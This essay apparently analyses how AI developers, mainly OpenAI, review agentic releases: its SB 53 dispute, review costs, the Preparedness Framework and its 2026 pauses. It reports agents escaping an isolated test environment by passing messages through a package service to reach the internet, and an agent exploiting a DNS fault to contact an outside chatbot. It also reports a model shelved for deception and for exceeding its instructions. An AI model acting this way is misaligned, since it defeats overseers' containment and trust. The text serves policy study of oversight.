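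The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required OpenAI to add protections against misalignment, and that the company had apparently not done so before launch. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that the extra protections were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

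OpenAI based that judgement on indirect tests and expert opinion, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI therefore could not show that the new model lacked the ability.

OpenAI also conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the system card, which came out with the product. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the original wording was clear. A company that settles an ambiguity at launch knows which reading will let the launch go ahead, so people may doubt its clarification even if it is honest.

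The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case also does not settle whether adding new tools to an existing model makes it "substantially modified", because GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model.

A similar argument began in July about a model that OpenAI had deployed only internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and asked whether the company disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, also thought the model met the threshold on a plain reading of the framework. Internal models are even harder for outsiders to assess than public ones, since SB 53 requires no public report for them.

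### How much the record says about developers' discretion

OpenAI's record gives some reason to trust its judgement about its most prominent agents. The company twice chose a High rating that its evidence did not strictly require, and it fixed the vulnerabilities that outside testers found in ChatGPT agent. However, these were large launches with new models, and the press and the company's critics were watching. A new permission setting or a longer time limit attracts much less attention, so OpenAI may not be as careful with changes like these.

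Public criticism is also an unreliable check. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. When Mahajan and a co-author publicly pointed out its missing card in March, they knew of nobody who had done so earlier, and a newer model had already replaced it. GPT-5.2 Pro was a named product with its own price, but a developer can change an agent's scaffold without giving it a new name, and critics who don't know about the change have no reason to ask for a review.

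## What a review costs and how release decisions weigh it

A rule requiring a review of every agentic release would cover changes that critics and customers never hear about. The developer would pay for each review, including the many that found nothing wrong, and would launch some products later than its rivals.

### What a developer pays for

Computing can be a small part of a review's cost. A run in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests cost about $10 on average. At that price, the company behind the chat assistant could give its April version 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, for about $10,000. The 3,000 runs needed to look for a one-in-1,000 failure would cost about $30,000.

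Skilled people are scarcer. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it worked with more than 100 outside testers before launching GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries, together spoke 45 languages, and had access to versions of the model for several months. No company could repeat testing on that scale every time it added a tool to a model.

Continuous assessment also takes substantial resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's stricter controls require 20% more computing during development. A developer that monitors all its models needs extra computing every day, whether or not it releases anything, so it can't assume that monitoring takes fewer resources than reviewing releases.

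Delay may cost more than any of these. If a review costs *c* to carry out and delays a finished feature by *d* days, and each day of delay costs the company *v*, the total cost is *c* + *d* × *v*. If *v* is $20,000, a full review that costs $100,000 to carry out and takes 30 days costs $700,000 in total, including $600,000 from the delay. A one-day automated check that costs $10,000 to run costs $30,000 in total.

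If an undetected fault in the release would do $10 million of damage and either review would catch it, the full review is worth its cost when the chance of such a fault is above 7%, and the quick check when the chance is above 0.3%. In practice the quick check would miss some faults, which raises its break-even point, but it would still cost less per fault found than the full review unless it missed more than 95% of them.

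The company's own calculation may differ because users and strangers suffer much of the damage. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of it, or $1 million, the full review pays for itself only when the chance of a fault is above 70%. An honest company that considered only its own costs would therefore skip many reviews that would be worthwhile for society. This is a better argument for outside rules than suspicion that developers act in bad faith.

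### Making reviews cheaper

OpenAI designed its process partly to save time. Its models now gain new abilities with less training than before, so it releases them more often. In response, it relies on automated tests that it can run on every covered model. It checks the results with what it calls deep dives, such as expert testing, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. The advisory group can order a deep dive when it needs more evidence.

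The chat assistant's company could use the same two levels. Suppose it makes 20 agentic releases a year. At the invented prices above, full reviews of all 20 would cost a total of $14 million. If it gave all 20 the quick check and then fully reviewed two of them, it would spend $2 million. The reasoning behind the EU code's lighter tests is similar.

The saving depends on the quick check detecting the right faults. If the check only measures hacking skill, it will pass an assistant that obeys hidden instructions in emails, however often the company runs the check. The company could guard against this by fully reviewing a small random sample of the releases that passed and counting the faults the quick check missed.

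Developers can also start the review earlier, since it delays a launch only if it is unfinished when the product is ready. The company behind the assistant knew in January that it would probably add a terminal, so it could have built the test web pages and planted files in February and tested prototypes in March. OpenAI similarly starts preparing safeguards when a system seems likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding.

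Companies can also reuse earlier work. Fake inboxes built for an April review can be used again in June, though they need new attacks. Arrangements with outside testers can be reused as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which people from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot has rules on secure access, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and such rules take time to agree on. But testers who already have access might examine a new tool in days, rather than the weeks a newly hired firm would need.

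### How a decision moves through OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had built the chat assistant on a model it rated High in cybersecurity, and now wanted to let the assistant run for hours without approval. If the company decided that its Preparedness Framework covered the change, staff would first run the automated tests. They would put the scores in a capabilities report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as runs that ended too early.

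The Safety Advisory Group would read the report and decide whether the model had now reached the next threshold, Critical. It could also postpone the decision and order a deep dive.

Next, staff would list the plausible ways the assistant could cause severe harm in its new form. For each one, they would choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and the minimum acceptable performance. They would need to pay particular attention to the monitor that replaces the user's approval. OpenAI suggests that testers could train a hostile agent, or play one themselves, and measure how many harmful actions the monitor detects. If the monitor only warns a user, OpenAI suggests studies showing that users with the relevant expertise understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. A user who has left the assistant to work overnight would not act on them in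 time.

The results go into the safeguards report. The advisory group then considers the model's capabilities, the threat, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the group asks for changes, it aims to keep them as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. For the assistant, the group might keep the approval step only for commands that reach other computers.

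OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the release decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster" a launch. They appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them.

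This procedure produces a written record and makes a named person responsible. However, the people who answer for lost revenue also choose the advisers and make management's final decision. The board is the main internal check on them, and it helps most if it hears about a disputed launch before release. The framework doesn't set a minimum time for any step, so the company can shorten testing to meet a tight launch date without breaking a rule.

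### Clauses that let competition count

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm than before. The company calls this marginal risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and may then adjust its safeguards only if it meets three conditions:

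- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause concerns the level of safeguards and does not excuse OpenAI from testing. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to assess both its own product and its rival's, which might take longer than the original review.

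Marginal risk is a reasonable consideration for misuse. If criminals can already rent an unprotected hacking agent from one company, a second company's refusals will stop fewer attacks. But it is a poor argument when the concern is accidents or prompt injection, because a user whose assistant deletes their files loses just as much whether or not a rival's assistant does the same. Each new agent that works without supervision adds more accidents, and these are among the main harms of an agentic release.

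The third condition also allows a gradual decline in protection. Suppose a careless developer's monitor catches 20% of harmful actions and a careful developer's catches 95%. The careful developer could let its catch rate fall to 30% and still be the more protective of the two. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy commits it to delays only in cases such as when it has a significant lead. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which concerns how careful rivals are, this condition concerns how far behind they are. A company with a long lead can pause without losing its position, but if it has no lead, pausing may leave the most advanced work to less careful developers.

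A lead is hard to measure when companies keep their strongest models private, and a company under pressure to launch has a reason to underestimate its own lead. Leads in agent products may also be short, since a rival can copy a browser tool much faster than it can train a new model. If the assistant's company applied a similar condition in June, it could probably name a competitor with a comparable product and conclude that it had not promised to delay.

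Both clauses were written for catastrophic risks and long pauses, so they do little to justify a company skipping two weeks of tests on a new tool.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, an internal OpenAI research model broke out of a closed-off environment during a cybersecurity test and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but could write files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service to leave each other messages and to get online.

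The next month, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model that had no part in the breach. It said that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity, and it had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access and tools. It also began to monitor every agentic use of the model, including during training.

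Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. The August pause was narrower than that, but at that stage OpenAI had not confirmed a Critical rating, only failed to rule one out. On 18 August it disclosed a broader measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its newest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run.

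OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and published Astra's system card two days later, 27 days after the first notice. OpenAI says Astra has the capability "with the right tools and access". The company released its first Critical model within a month of the warning, after adding safeguards. The dates alone don't show whether the preparations were efficient or the review was rushed.

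A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, halted OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent in training had found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. During the pause, OpenAI found the cause and added two independent barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

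The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though they covered different work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that pausing training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI proposes thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of delaying, because rivals would have to wait too.

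### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

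OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). That improvement would have counted as progress in a capability evaluation, but OpenAI needed tests of the model's conduct to find out that it was unfit to work alone.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared the decision to halt the rollout to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli noted that staying within limits and reporting accurately matter more when an agent can access files and accounts. Testing one agent may not be enough, since groups of agents can behave differently from any single member. If a company let several copies of the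 chat assistant work together, that would be another change the January tests did not cover.

Others welcomed the result but objected to how OpenAI had reached it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In the Science Media Centre collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying fault.

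That warning applies to the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The card covers a new Astra model and has sections on internal deployment and "blocker deception". If the October launch had gone ahead, customers would have had a stronger Astra two and a half to seven weeks sooner. The delay is a real drawback, but a modest one compared with giving a deceptive agent access to customers' accounts.

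### Are slower reviews worse for defenders?

The best case against delay comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. A hospital's security team could use an agent that searches software for flaws on its own. If a review delays that agent by a month, attackers may exploit a flaw it would have found, so a delay can also do permanent harm.

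A delay mostly hurts defenders if attackers already have a comparable agent, but holds back both sides if nobody has one. A developer can reduce the harm by giving defenders access before everyone else. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted users, so OpenAI can help the hospital while it is still reviewing the public version. This works less well for small organisations that nobody has vetted.

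OpenAI does not use the defender's window as a reason to skip reviews. In the same document, it asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

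For most other agents, a delay means users lose convenience and productive work. Two weeks without overnight runs would annoy the assistant's customers, but they could still use the version that asks for approval. Delaying a change to an existing product harms users less than delaying a new product, because they keep what they already have.

Critics argue that reviews have become too short. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can shorten a review without weakening it, since a computer can run overnight the tests that once took people weeks. But it speeds up only the tests that a company already has. OpenAI's tests missed the behaviour of its long-running model because nobody had yet written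 tests that would catch it, and people need time to think of new tests.

A developer could provide better evidence by publishing how long each launch's review lasted and which serious faults were found afterwards. If another week of testing would repeatedly have caught such faults, the reviews were too short. If the faults appeared only after months of unusual use, a longer review would not have helped much, and the developer should spend more on monitoring.

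### New tools or new models?

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, because the safeguards differ between stages. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of what changes.

During research, the model works in isolation and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Strict controls are necessary partly because researchers may use larger set-ups than any customer, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this access as a major change in risk. Before granting it, the company tests whether the model evades security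 restrictions and replays records of real coding work to see how it tends to behave.

Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests and publishes a system card for its most advanced models. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. It examines the alerts its monitors raised while staff used the model, so internal use provides evidence for the next review, much as a staged deployment would.

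The table compares these reviews with OpenAI's earlier decisions in 2026.

| Decision | Model involved | Part that tools or access played |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of some work on Astra, 7 August | New, unreleased | The Critical threshold assumes that the model has tools |
| Two-week training pause, disclosed 18 August | New, unreleased | It followed a breach in which agents found a way onto the internet |
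| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | In training | An agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | New, unreleased | None directly, though access makes the same conduct more harmful |
| Reviews between stages, November | The same model at each stage | Each stage gives the model more access or more users |

Every pause and cancellation involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. None involved holding back a new tool or a longer time limit from a model already on sale. The 2026 record therefore shows that the company will delay new models at considerable cost, but it doesn't show that the company would do the same for the chat assistant's April or June release.

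Access still mattered a great deal, since the July breach and the September pause both began when agents reached something that was supposed to be closed to them. Under the November stages, new affordances alone can trigger a review. OpenAI now requires one when a model moves from isolation to the company's own systems, even if nobody has retrained it.

But the stages end with the public launch. The chat assistant was already in external deployment in February, so adding a terminal in April and removing the approval step in June would not move it to another stage. For those releases, OpenAI would have to rely on the older rule in its Preparedness Framework about significant changes in deployment conditions. The company could cover such releases by adding stages for a product's first access to a terminal and its first long run without approval, each with its own review.
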